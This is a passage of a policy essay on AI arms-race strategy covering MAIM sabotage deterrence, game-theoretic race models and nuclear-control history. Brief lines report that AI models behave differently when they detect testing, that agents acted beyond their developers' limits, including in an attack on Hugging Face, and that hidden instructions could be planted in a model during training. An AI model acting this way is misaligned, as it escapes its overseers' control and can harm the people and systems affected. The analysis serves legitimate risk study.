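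Debs and Monteiro's theory helps explain why MAIM might work. A state gains nothing by starting a project that its rivals will see and destroy. But the theory also implies that rivals may attack by mistake if they can't see clearly what a state is doing. For MAIM to work, then, rivals must be able to observe AI projects and damage data centres, and governments must believe the threats and share some understanding of what would provoke an attack. Critics doubt that all these conditions hold.

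### Can rivals tell when to act?

Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a more powerful model. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a state could therefore miss the advance that lets its rival dominate, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and sabotage it needlessly.

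Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to set the threshold at an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They think this would usually take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reply that AI has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. A leader could approach the threshold in steps each too small to justify an attack.

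Recent AI progress shows how hard it would be for a rival to decide when to act. Chinese officials who read that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026 would have had no obvious reason to act then if they hadn't acted when the figure was 20%.

David Abecassis gives a further reason for doubt in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI. An ordinary improvement in programming ability can make a model better at AI research, and even developers can't predict how large the improvement will be. Developers can also make a finished model much more capable by giving it better tools. A state that wanted to stop automated AI research might therefore have to threaten a rival over ordinary commercial models.

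He also finds a circular argument in the proposal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would then show them when sabotage is justified. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect. To get the first inspections, it might have to threaten targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, which would look like blackmail.

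Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not require an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments could also clarify their thresholds through ongoing talks, and early sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

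This is a reasonable answer to the demand for precision, but it works better for power grids than for AI research. A government that shuts down another country's electricity knows it is being hostile, whereas a company training its next model thinks it is doing its normal work, and its government may agree. Early sabotage might take both the company and its government completely by surprise.

### Would sabotage stop an AI project?

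Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are easy to attack. Data centres contain billions of dollars' worth of equipment and are too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Abecassis, of MIRI, replies that damage from sabotage is usually temporary. Developers who notice interference with a training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Chips differ in design and belong to different companies, so an attack on them would probably spread more slowly, and operators could turn off the power. In the simulation exercises he has taken part in, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but neither side managed to stop AI development. He acknowledges that this is a small sample,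 and the players' assumptions largely determine the results.

The advantage in computing power roughly indicates how much an attacker would have to destroy. Figures from 80,000 Hours imply that each halving of American companies' computing power would set them back by 3.25 months, so destroying three-quarters of their chips would set them back by six and a half months. With 16 times as much computing power as China, the United States would have to lose 15 of every 16 chips to fall to China's level. An attacker could do better by hitting the few largest data centres, if the leading project depended on them and couldn't quickly move its work elsewhere.

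Bombs would also leave the trained models intact if their developers had stored backups of the weights elsewhere. The attack would slow the leader's research and reduce the number of model copies it could run, but the leader would still have the most capable model. An attack would therefore do little about a dangerous hacking model that needs only a few chips.

Subtler sabotage might achieve more. Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China could hide malicious instructions in an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then be unable to trust the model with military tasks, even if it worked perfectly. But they would have an obvious reason to check the model, and a false claim would lose its effect if engineers became confident enough in the results.

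Theft could also reduce a rival's fear without destroying anything. A contributor to the MAIM proposal, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, says stealing a model's weights is arguably a form of maiming because it narrows the gap. If this is right, poor security at American laboratories makes an attack less likely. But if China can steal the weights, other governments and criminals may be able to steal them too. The United States would have to accept that danger and give up much of the lead it had been racing for.

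### Would a government believe the threat?

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr replied to the proposal in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They argued that even a credible threat of attack might fail, because a state that stops its project loses about as much as it would if a rival destroyed it. The state might as well continue, since the attack might never come or might not work.

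The threat would deter more if the attack also did other damage, for instance to the power grid. Abecassis makes this point using the distinction in military strategy between deterrence by denial, which threatens to make an action fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make the state that takes it suffer even if it succeeds. He thinks the threat of delay is too weak to deter a rival on its way to world dominance, so states would turn to punishment, which is more likely to start a war.

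Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state keeps racing. The state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, leaving less for research, and it might choose less alarming methods. If it ignored every warning, others would have clear evidence of its intentions. These would be real benefits, but they fall short of the original promise, which was to deter a determined rival, not just slow it. The evidence would also arrive when the danger of war was highest.

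Wildeford and Delaney think a state that wants to sabotage its rival could be deterred by the risk of retaliation. In 2018 the American government said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the possibility of American dominance to an immediate risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American threat as evidence that vague warnings work. If they do, they protect American data centres as well as power stations, and China's threat to attack those data centres becomes harder to believe.

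The United States could strengthen this protection on purpose. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it threatens massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, protects its data centres and hides its research progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, hiding the research is the most dangerous part because it makes a mistaken attack more likely.

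Delaney later estimated how likely MAIM is to work. In his version of the argument, three things have to happen. China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (a 70% chance, by his estimate). It must then take action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%), and the United States must back down to avoid a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about 25%.

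His figures also imply a 42% chance that China carries out attacks of that severity, and a 0.42 × 0.4 ≈ 17% chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. These are one researcher's guesses, and the six-month test is demanding, given how much computing power an attacker might have to destroy. Still, they imply that for every three cases in which the threat produces restraint, there would be about two in which China attacks and the United States carries on, so someone could think that MAIM describes a real danger and still not want to rely on it.

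### How likely is an attack between nuclear powers?

No state has attacked a major nuclear power to stop it from developing a technology. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, examines whether AI could change this and sets out the factors that would push a state towards a preventive attack. Burdette and Demelash are among the writers who consider such an attack least likely, while Hendrycks and his co-authors are among those who consider it most likely.

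Rendall and colleagues, who draw on this work, give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over work that looks harmless. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

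Much of the disagreement depends on what leaders would believe. Suppose that bombing a rival's data centres carries a 5% risk of nuclear retaliation, and that a hostile superintelligence would be as bad for the attacker as that retaliation. Leaving aside the attack's other drawbacks, it makes sense only if the chance that the project would produce a hostile superintelligence, multiplied by the chance that bombing would prevent this, is above 5%. If leaders put these chances at 10% and 30%, the product is 3% and they should hold back, but if they become convinced that the first is 50%, the product rises to 15% and they should attack.

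Warnings about superintelligence could therefore increase the danger of war even if they are true. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, describes the dilemma this creates for people who advise governments. They can explain how powerful AI might become, which could make leaders more willing to attack, or keep quiet and hope that the technology proves stabilising. But if they keep quiet, leaders might learn the stakes in the middle of a crisis, without having had time to agree on rules.

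China also has reasons to expect that it can stay close behind the leader. Russia has a much weaker AI industry and thousands of nuclear warheads. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in that position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Delaney agrees that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leader. An agreement between the United States and China would not remove this danger unless it also reassured Russia.

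An AI race could also cause a war without anyone bombing a data centre. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. They also warn that one side could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had disabled some of its systems in a secret cyberattack. Both governments might then expect to win. Neither side can easily measure the other's AI the way satellites counted missiles in 1961.

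### What if coming second mattered less?

A state that fears losing can also rush its system into use. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that AGI would give the winner such a large advantage that both sides would launch unfinished, unsafe systems to avoid coming second. It calls this the "suicide region". It also claims that the rational course is to ignore the danger, because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize.

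Sharing a risk doesn't make it smaller for the state that takes it. Suppose victory is worth 100 units, coming second 60 and extinction 0, and that launching early has a 50% chance of causing extinction. Launching early is then worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, so a state that expects its rival to wait until its system is safe should accept second place. But if the rival is about to launch an equally dangerous system, holding back is worth only 0.5 × 60 = 30, and the state should launch first. The shared risk therefore encourages haste only when a state expects its rival to take the risk anyway, a condition the essay's claim leaves out.

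Preventive attacks and early launches become less attractive if coming second is less dangerous. Two proposals from RAND researchers start from this idea. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. In the Cold War, for example, both sides put missiles on submarines, which an enemy could not destroy in a surprise attack, so neither had to fear that waiting would leave it defenceless.

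This approach conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable. An American government that followed Frelinger and Mueller would protect its AI industry so well that a rival would gain little by attacking it. It could do this without an agreement and without deciding whether superintelligence is near. But Chinese leaders who could no longer slow an American project by sabotage would feel safer only if they were confident that their own nuclear forces and military networks could survive whatever the American system might do, and neither government yet knows what that would take.

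## Does racing make losing control of AI more likely?

In July 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered physicists at Berkeley to discuss how to design an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to start nuclear fusion in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the oceans. If the reaction spread, it would kill everything on Earth. Hans Bethe soon found mistakes in Teller's assumptions, but Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to Michigan and discuss the danger with Arthur Compton.

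Compton wrote in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), that accepting Nazi slavery would have been better than running any chance of ending mankind. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported, after interviewing him, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. That figure depends on her account of a conversation 17 years after the event. Bethe later rejected the story and said that ignition had been impossible.

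Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a Los Alamos report finished a year after the first test. A nuclear fire can spread through air only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy as radiation. Even with assumptions that favoured ignition, they found that the air would always lose energy faster than fusion heated it. They still recommended further work because the argument was complex and there were few experiments to support it.

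Physicists could settle this question in advance because it came down to comparing two rates, and they could deal with what they didn't know by assuming the worst. They could still have missed something, as the designers of an American hydrogen bomb did in 1954. It exploded with two and a half times the expected force because they had assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react.

Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. Developers reward a model for doing what they want, but as Rendall and colleagues explain, many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. The best models can often detect when they are being tested, and they sometimes behave differently as a result. In 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set, including in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, so developers can't assume they have control.

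Writers on technology races often use the 1942 scare that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere as an example of a state accepting a terrible risk because it feared a rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), attributes the decision to continue partly to fear of a German bomb. That could explain why the work continued in 1942, but Germany had surrendered two months before the first test in July 1945. The physicists also checked the danger with almost no delay to the project, so the episode doesn't show what they would have done if safety had required a two-year delay.

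### A model of cutting corners

Most formal work on this problem starts from a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The model has five quantities:

- **Capability (*c*)** is how good a team is at building AI. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
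- **Safety (*s*)** is how careful the team chooses to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **The score** is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- **The chance of disaster** is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level.
- **Hostility (*e*)** is how much a team minds losing, from 0 to 1. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster.

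Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − 0.3. Winning that way is worth about *s* − 0.3 to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the level of hostility. The follower has no reason to overtake if this is worth at least as much as winning, which is true when *s* is at most 0.3/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the hostility, up to a maximum of 1.

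At the maximum hostility of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If hostility is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. A smaller lead raises the chance of disaster, which reaches 90% with a lead of 0.1 and maximum hostility.

The next table shows the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, with μ set to 1.

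| What each team knows | 2 teams, hostility 0.5 | 2 teams, hostility 1 | 5 teams, hostility 0.5 | 5 teams, hostility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More hostility between teams makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams does too, except that it can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than corner-cutting for winning and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

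The race is safest when no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, because a team that learns it is weak has more reason to take risks. When hostility is 0.5, the risk in the table is lower if teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own. But if μ is 2, so that capability counts for more, two teams at maximum hostility have a 33% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows its rival's. Even a very capable leader cuts back on safety if it can see a rival close behind.

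These percentages should not be read as forecasts, because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If good precautions barely slow a team down, as in 1942, even fierce rivals would take them. When safety does slow a team down, the model can help show which changes raise or lower the danger.

### Luck and knowledge of rivals

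The highest score always wins in that model, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model so that a state ahead by some gap in score wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*m* × gap</sup>), where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The race's decisiveness, *m*, is how reliably a small lead produces victory. With a gap of 0.3, the leader wins about 65% of the time if *m* is 2 and 95% of the time if *m* is 10.

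Risk generally increases with decisiveness, the degree to which a lead in capability, rather than luck, determines the winner. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners. In the paper's main example, knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. States that discover a wide gap can relax, while states that discover a narrow one rush, and the rushing outweighs the relaxation only when small leads are very decisive.

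This limits the value of spying on a rival. Learning that the rival isn't racing can prevent a needless rush, but learning that it is only weeks behind can lead a country to race recklessly. The United States and China already know a good deal about each other's position in AI, because testers publish how far apart their released models are. So people who believe a lead of a few months would be decisive should expect a more dangerous race than people who don't.

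Emery-Xu and colleagues add that the loser can also cause a disaster, for instance by testing a dangerous system before the winner finishes. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious. Each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, assuming that both states' precautions matter equally, that hostility is at its maximum and that neither state knows its own capability. The exception is when complete safety would have been worthwhile anyway.

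Their historical evidence is weaker than their mathematics. They argue that American scientists put less weight on safety as the bomb began to look achievable. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, physicists had stopped publishing, and funding had risen sharply. This shows that a clearer goal intensified the race, but not that scientists put less weight on safety, because publishing the results also helped Germany and so wasn't a safety measure.

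A better example is the Soviet biological weapons programme. Anthrax escaped from one of its laboratories in Sverdlovsk and killed scores of people. The Soviet Union was racing against an American programme that Nixon had already ended. The accident shows that a state can lose control of a weapon while competing with a rival that has stopped, though it doesn't prove that haste caused the leak.

### When better safety research raises the risk

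In the models above, a team chooses its safety level once. Stafford and colleagues instead model two states that learn more about a technology over time. In every period, each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race, and each knows how much the other has learned.

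In one modeled example of a race between two states, one starts ahead and hostility is fairly low, at 0.3. If the most powerful version of the AI has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states wait. If the follower then catches up, both deploy only the weaker version, which has a 5% chance of disaster. If the powerful version's risk is below about 17%, both deploy it immediately. A safety advance that cuts the powerful version's risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous, because states that would have settled for a 5% risk now accept 16%. Drivers may similarly go faster in cars with better brakes.

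The total risk still falls again once safety research makes the technology safe enough. More hostile states reach that point sooner because they would deploy a dangerous system anyway, so making it safer changes their behaviour less. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when rivals are holding back because they consider the technology too dangerous.

The result depends on governments recognising the risk and responding to it. A government that already thinks its system is safe won't deploy it sooner if someone makes it safer. The model also optimistically assumes that a state that fully masters the technology can no longer cause a disaster. Nobody knows how long mastering AI would take, or whether developers could master one system before building a more capable one.

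Stafford and colleagues also find that close races are not always the most dangerous. If hostility is moderate, or the follower is too weak to win even by cutting corners, the follower waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. But a very hostile follower with a reasonable chance of winning will gamble while it is behind, and the danger falls once it catches up because it no longer needs to. Armstrong and colleagues don't get this result when capabilities are public, because in their model the follower can't win by luck and the leader always chooses just enough speed to stay ahead.

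### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

The teams in Armstrong's model can choose how carefully to race, but they can't leave the race. A government first has to decide whether to race at all, and many people argue that it must, because it is better off racing whatever its rival does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, represent this view with a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They think the dangers of a race reduce the 2 to 1. But racing is still better for a state whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, 1 instead of 0 if the rival races), so a state that can't influence its rival should still race. Their case against racing depends on states being able to influence their rivals, through cooperation or deterrence.

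Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show that the dilemma can disappear if a catastrophe is bad enough. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to "pause", which means putting safety first. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while one that pauses has none. The 15% is a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and is 50,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton.

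A safe victory is worth 1 to a state. If winning is all that matters, a safe defeat is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −*C*, so *C* measures how much worse it is than a safe defeat. The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible. Each number in the table is a state's expected payoff. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

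| What the two states do | *C* = 1 | *C* = 2 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.45 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.06 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.13 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, the race is a prisoner's dilemma: each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer to pause together. Above about 1.6, it becomes the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described, in which each state should pause if it expects the other to. Above about 8.9, each should pause even if the other races. Armstrong and colleagues could not have found these shifts because they never allow a disaster to be worse than a hated rival's victory.

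Pausing also becomes more attractive when there is more uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, for the same reason that luck made it more attractive in Emery-Xu's model. Doubling that uncertainty lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8. Assuming that racing is less dangerous makes pausing less attractive. If racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe and gave correspondingly less speed, a catastrophe would have to be about 2.9 units worse than defeat before the states could agree to pause.

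According to Roussel and colleagues, the 2025 RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the two kinds of dilemma in one model. The model includes what states earn from AI before anyone reaches AGI, what they believe about the costs, and how soon they expect AGI. A state that profits from each new AI system has a reason to keep going even if it doubts that winning would be decisive. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a state gains nothing until someone wins.

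The outcome therefore depends on what governments believe about a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the risk more seriously, citing the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. But Rendall and colleagues note that, more recently, the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. Two governments can also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, which the model doesn't allow for. If only one of them considers it ten times worse than defeat, that government may pause while the other races.

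### Three risks of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race exposes the United States to three dangers: losing the race, provoking a war, and humanity losing control of AI. States faced the first two in earlier arms races, but the third is new. Rendall and colleagues think it could be the worst, because a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger both the winner and the loser.

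They give several reasons why racing would make a loss of control more likely:

- Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so reckless developers have an advantage.
- A race takes time, money and researchers away from safety.
- Secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks and for the two countries to work together on safety.
- When several developers judge separately whether a system is safe, the least cautious one decides for everyone.

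The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will release a dangerous system, even if none of them is reckless. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before more capable ones replace them. They will have learned less about safety by the time any given level arrives. A state could make up for this by putting twice as many people and computers to work on safety, but competition gives it a reason to use them to build better models instead. Many safety methods also work only if the developer can stop. For example, a test that reveals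 a dangerous model is of little use if the company will release the model anyway because a rival is about to release its own.

Supporters of racing reply that safety research depends on progress in AI. Researchers can't be sure that methods which work on weak models will work on strong ones until they have strong models to study, and better models could do much of the research for them. This is a good argument against stopping too early, but researchers also need time to use each new model, and a race shortens that time. Safety also requires some things that AI can't speed up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention laws, public debate and an agreement that would give the losing state less reason to go to war.

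Rendall and colleagues suggest that each country should share what it learns about keeping AI under control, even without an agreement, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Stafford's model is a reason for some caution about sharing, because a rival that has held back for fear of losing control might deploy its system sooner once it has better safety methods. This objection is weaker if the rival is already determined to deploy, which is also when a race is most dangerous.

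### Would a cautious leader be safer than a tie?

As part of the strategic case for racing, Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to make its systems safe. Armstrong's model partly supports him. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety rises in direct proportion to its lead. At a hostility of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety.

The formulas of Roussel and colleagues allow a more direct comparison. Suppose that one state is far enough ahead to win nine times in ten if both make the same choice, and that *C* is 2. The leader then does best to pause, because it will probably win anyway. The follower does best to race, which raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Only the follower takes risks, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.33 × 0.15, or about 5%. If the two states were level, they might trust each other and both pause,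 with no risk, or distrust each other and both race, with a 15% risk. The risk with a cautious leader is therefore lower than in a tie without trust, but higher than in a tie with it.

A cautious leader also can't make the follower cautious. In Stafford's model, a very hostile follower cuts corners on safety if it still has a reasonable chance of winning. American chip controls could reduce this danger if they leave China too weak to win even by cutting corners, but could increase it if they make China more hostile while it is still able to win.

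The models start with one side already ahead, so they leave out the risks that both sides take while one side gains that lead. Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner assumes the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety. In Armstrong's model, the leader becomes more careful because it considers a disaster as bad as the worst possible defeat. A leader that doesn't believe a disaster is possible would use a larger lead to get further ahead.

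American models' seven-month lead over Chinese ones is also much longer than any one American company's lead over the next. In Armstrong's model, a team's safety depends on its lead over the next team, whatever country that team is in. An American company that slowed down to make its AI safer would probably fall behind another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. The United States can use its seven-month lead to make AI safer only if its leading companies slow down together.

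## Could agreement or restraint have stopped the nuclear race?

People who think the nuclear arms race could have stopped early usually point to one of two moments. In June 1946 the United States proposed that every country, including itself, give up atomic weapons and let an international authority run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, but the talks had failed by the end of the year. In January 1950 President Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, although his government's scientific advisers had urged him not to.

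### From Bohr to Baruch

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued for international control before anyone had built a bomb. In 1944 he met Churchill and then Roosevelt, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project and start negotiating. He warned of an arms race but did not explain how control would work. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but the meeting mainly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

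That September, Vannevar Bush and his colleague James Conant told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. They were right on both points. In November 1945 Bush proposed control in stages. Countries would first share basic science, then admit inspectors, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, adopted a version of this plan after finding that the bomb did not help him in negotiations. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

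Dean Acheson, Byrnes's deputy, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company, oversaw the detailed American plan, and Robert Oppenheimer led the experts who wrote it. In their March 1946 report, they assumed that inspectors could not reliably catch a country that secretly diverted material from its own nuclear plants to bombs. They therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any country that built such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

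The authority would have spread its plants among many countries, so that none would have a large head start if the scheme collapsed. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that enforcement would have relied on openness and cooperation, not on immediate punishment. The report also wrongly claimed that the authority could "denature" uranium so that it would work in power stations but not in bombs.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch changed it a good deal before telling the commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," in a speech quoted by the Carnegie Endowment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan.

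| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | The authority owns and runs the mines | Private companies can mine | No international ownership |
| Violations | Other countries get early warning | Swift punishment, possibly atomic attack, with no Security Council veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws, and the veto remains |
| American bombs | Handed over in phases, with no date for ending production | Handed over late, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

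The United States would not destroy its bombs first, and historians think Soviet leaders never expected it to. Both governments were soon negotiating mainly for propaganda. On 1 July, 17 days after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

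### Why did the talks fail?

Many historians think Stalin would never have agreed. He had committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima, did not seem to fear an arms race, and opposed letting foreign inspectors into his country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either.

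Others blame the plan's terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made a similar criticism at the time, comparing the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards: the United States lacked information about its research and about its uranium. In his view, the United States was asking to see both cards before deciding whether to keep playing. If it then walked away, it would still have its bombs and would also know where the Soviet mines were.

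Boudreaux and colleagues infer that no country will accept an AI agreement that locks in a rival's lead. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to win the race and then offer China a deal, because Chinese leaders would have the same reason Stalin had to try to catch up before agreeing to one.

American politics and secrecy also hurt the chances of an agreement. Baruch filled his team with friends who knew little about atomic energy, and he made abolishing the Security Council veto his main goal. Critics pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, since countries could go to war against a violator whatever the Council decided. But Baruch had told the public that abolishing it was important, which left him little room to compromise. Many scientists who supported international control spent much of 1946 on a separate fight over whether soldiers or civilians should run nuclear policy at home.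 News of a Soviet spy ring that February gave opponents of sharing information another argument.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, and that better policymaking probably would not have saved them. Even the Acheson-Lilienthal Report would have let the United States keep making bombs while the new authority was being set up. A fairer timetable would still have required inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington. Those inspections would have revealed the location of every Soviet nuclear plant to the American air force when the Soviet Union had no bombs to retaliate with.

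Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength or less conflict over Europe. They also warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Stalin's opposition is probably the best single explanation for the failure, but nobody tested it by offering him a deal in which the United States gave up its bombs early.

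### The hydrogen bomb

In October 1949, a month after Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test, the General Advisory Committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Oppenheimer, considered whether to build a hydrogen bomb. The eight members present all opposed a crash programme. Nobody yet knew how to make the bomb work, and producing materials for it would reduce the output of ordinary atomic bombs. The bomb's power also had no limit, so six members thought it might become a weapon of genocide and that the United States should never build one. They argued that even if the Soviet Union built one, American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate against an attack.

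Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two members present, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but made American restraint conditional. They wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Their proposal avoided the inspection problem that had defeated Baruch, because a country would have to test a hydrogen bomb before relying on it, and others would probably detect the test from outside its borders.

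Supporters of the hydrogen bomb, including the physicist Edward Teller and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought a Soviet monopoly on it would be intolerable. Truman agreed. On 31 January 1950 he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and ended the meeting after about seven minutes. Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying a week earlier, and American officials did not know that the design he had passed on was unworkable.

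Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States would have lost little by waiting to develop the hydrogen bomb. The first full American test came 33 months after Truman's decision. A crash programme of the same length, started only after the Soviet test of August 1953, would have finished in May 1956, six months after the first Soviet two-stage bomb. During those months the United States would still have had well over a thousand atomic bombs, and it had tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union would not have had time to build a large thermonuclear arsenal.

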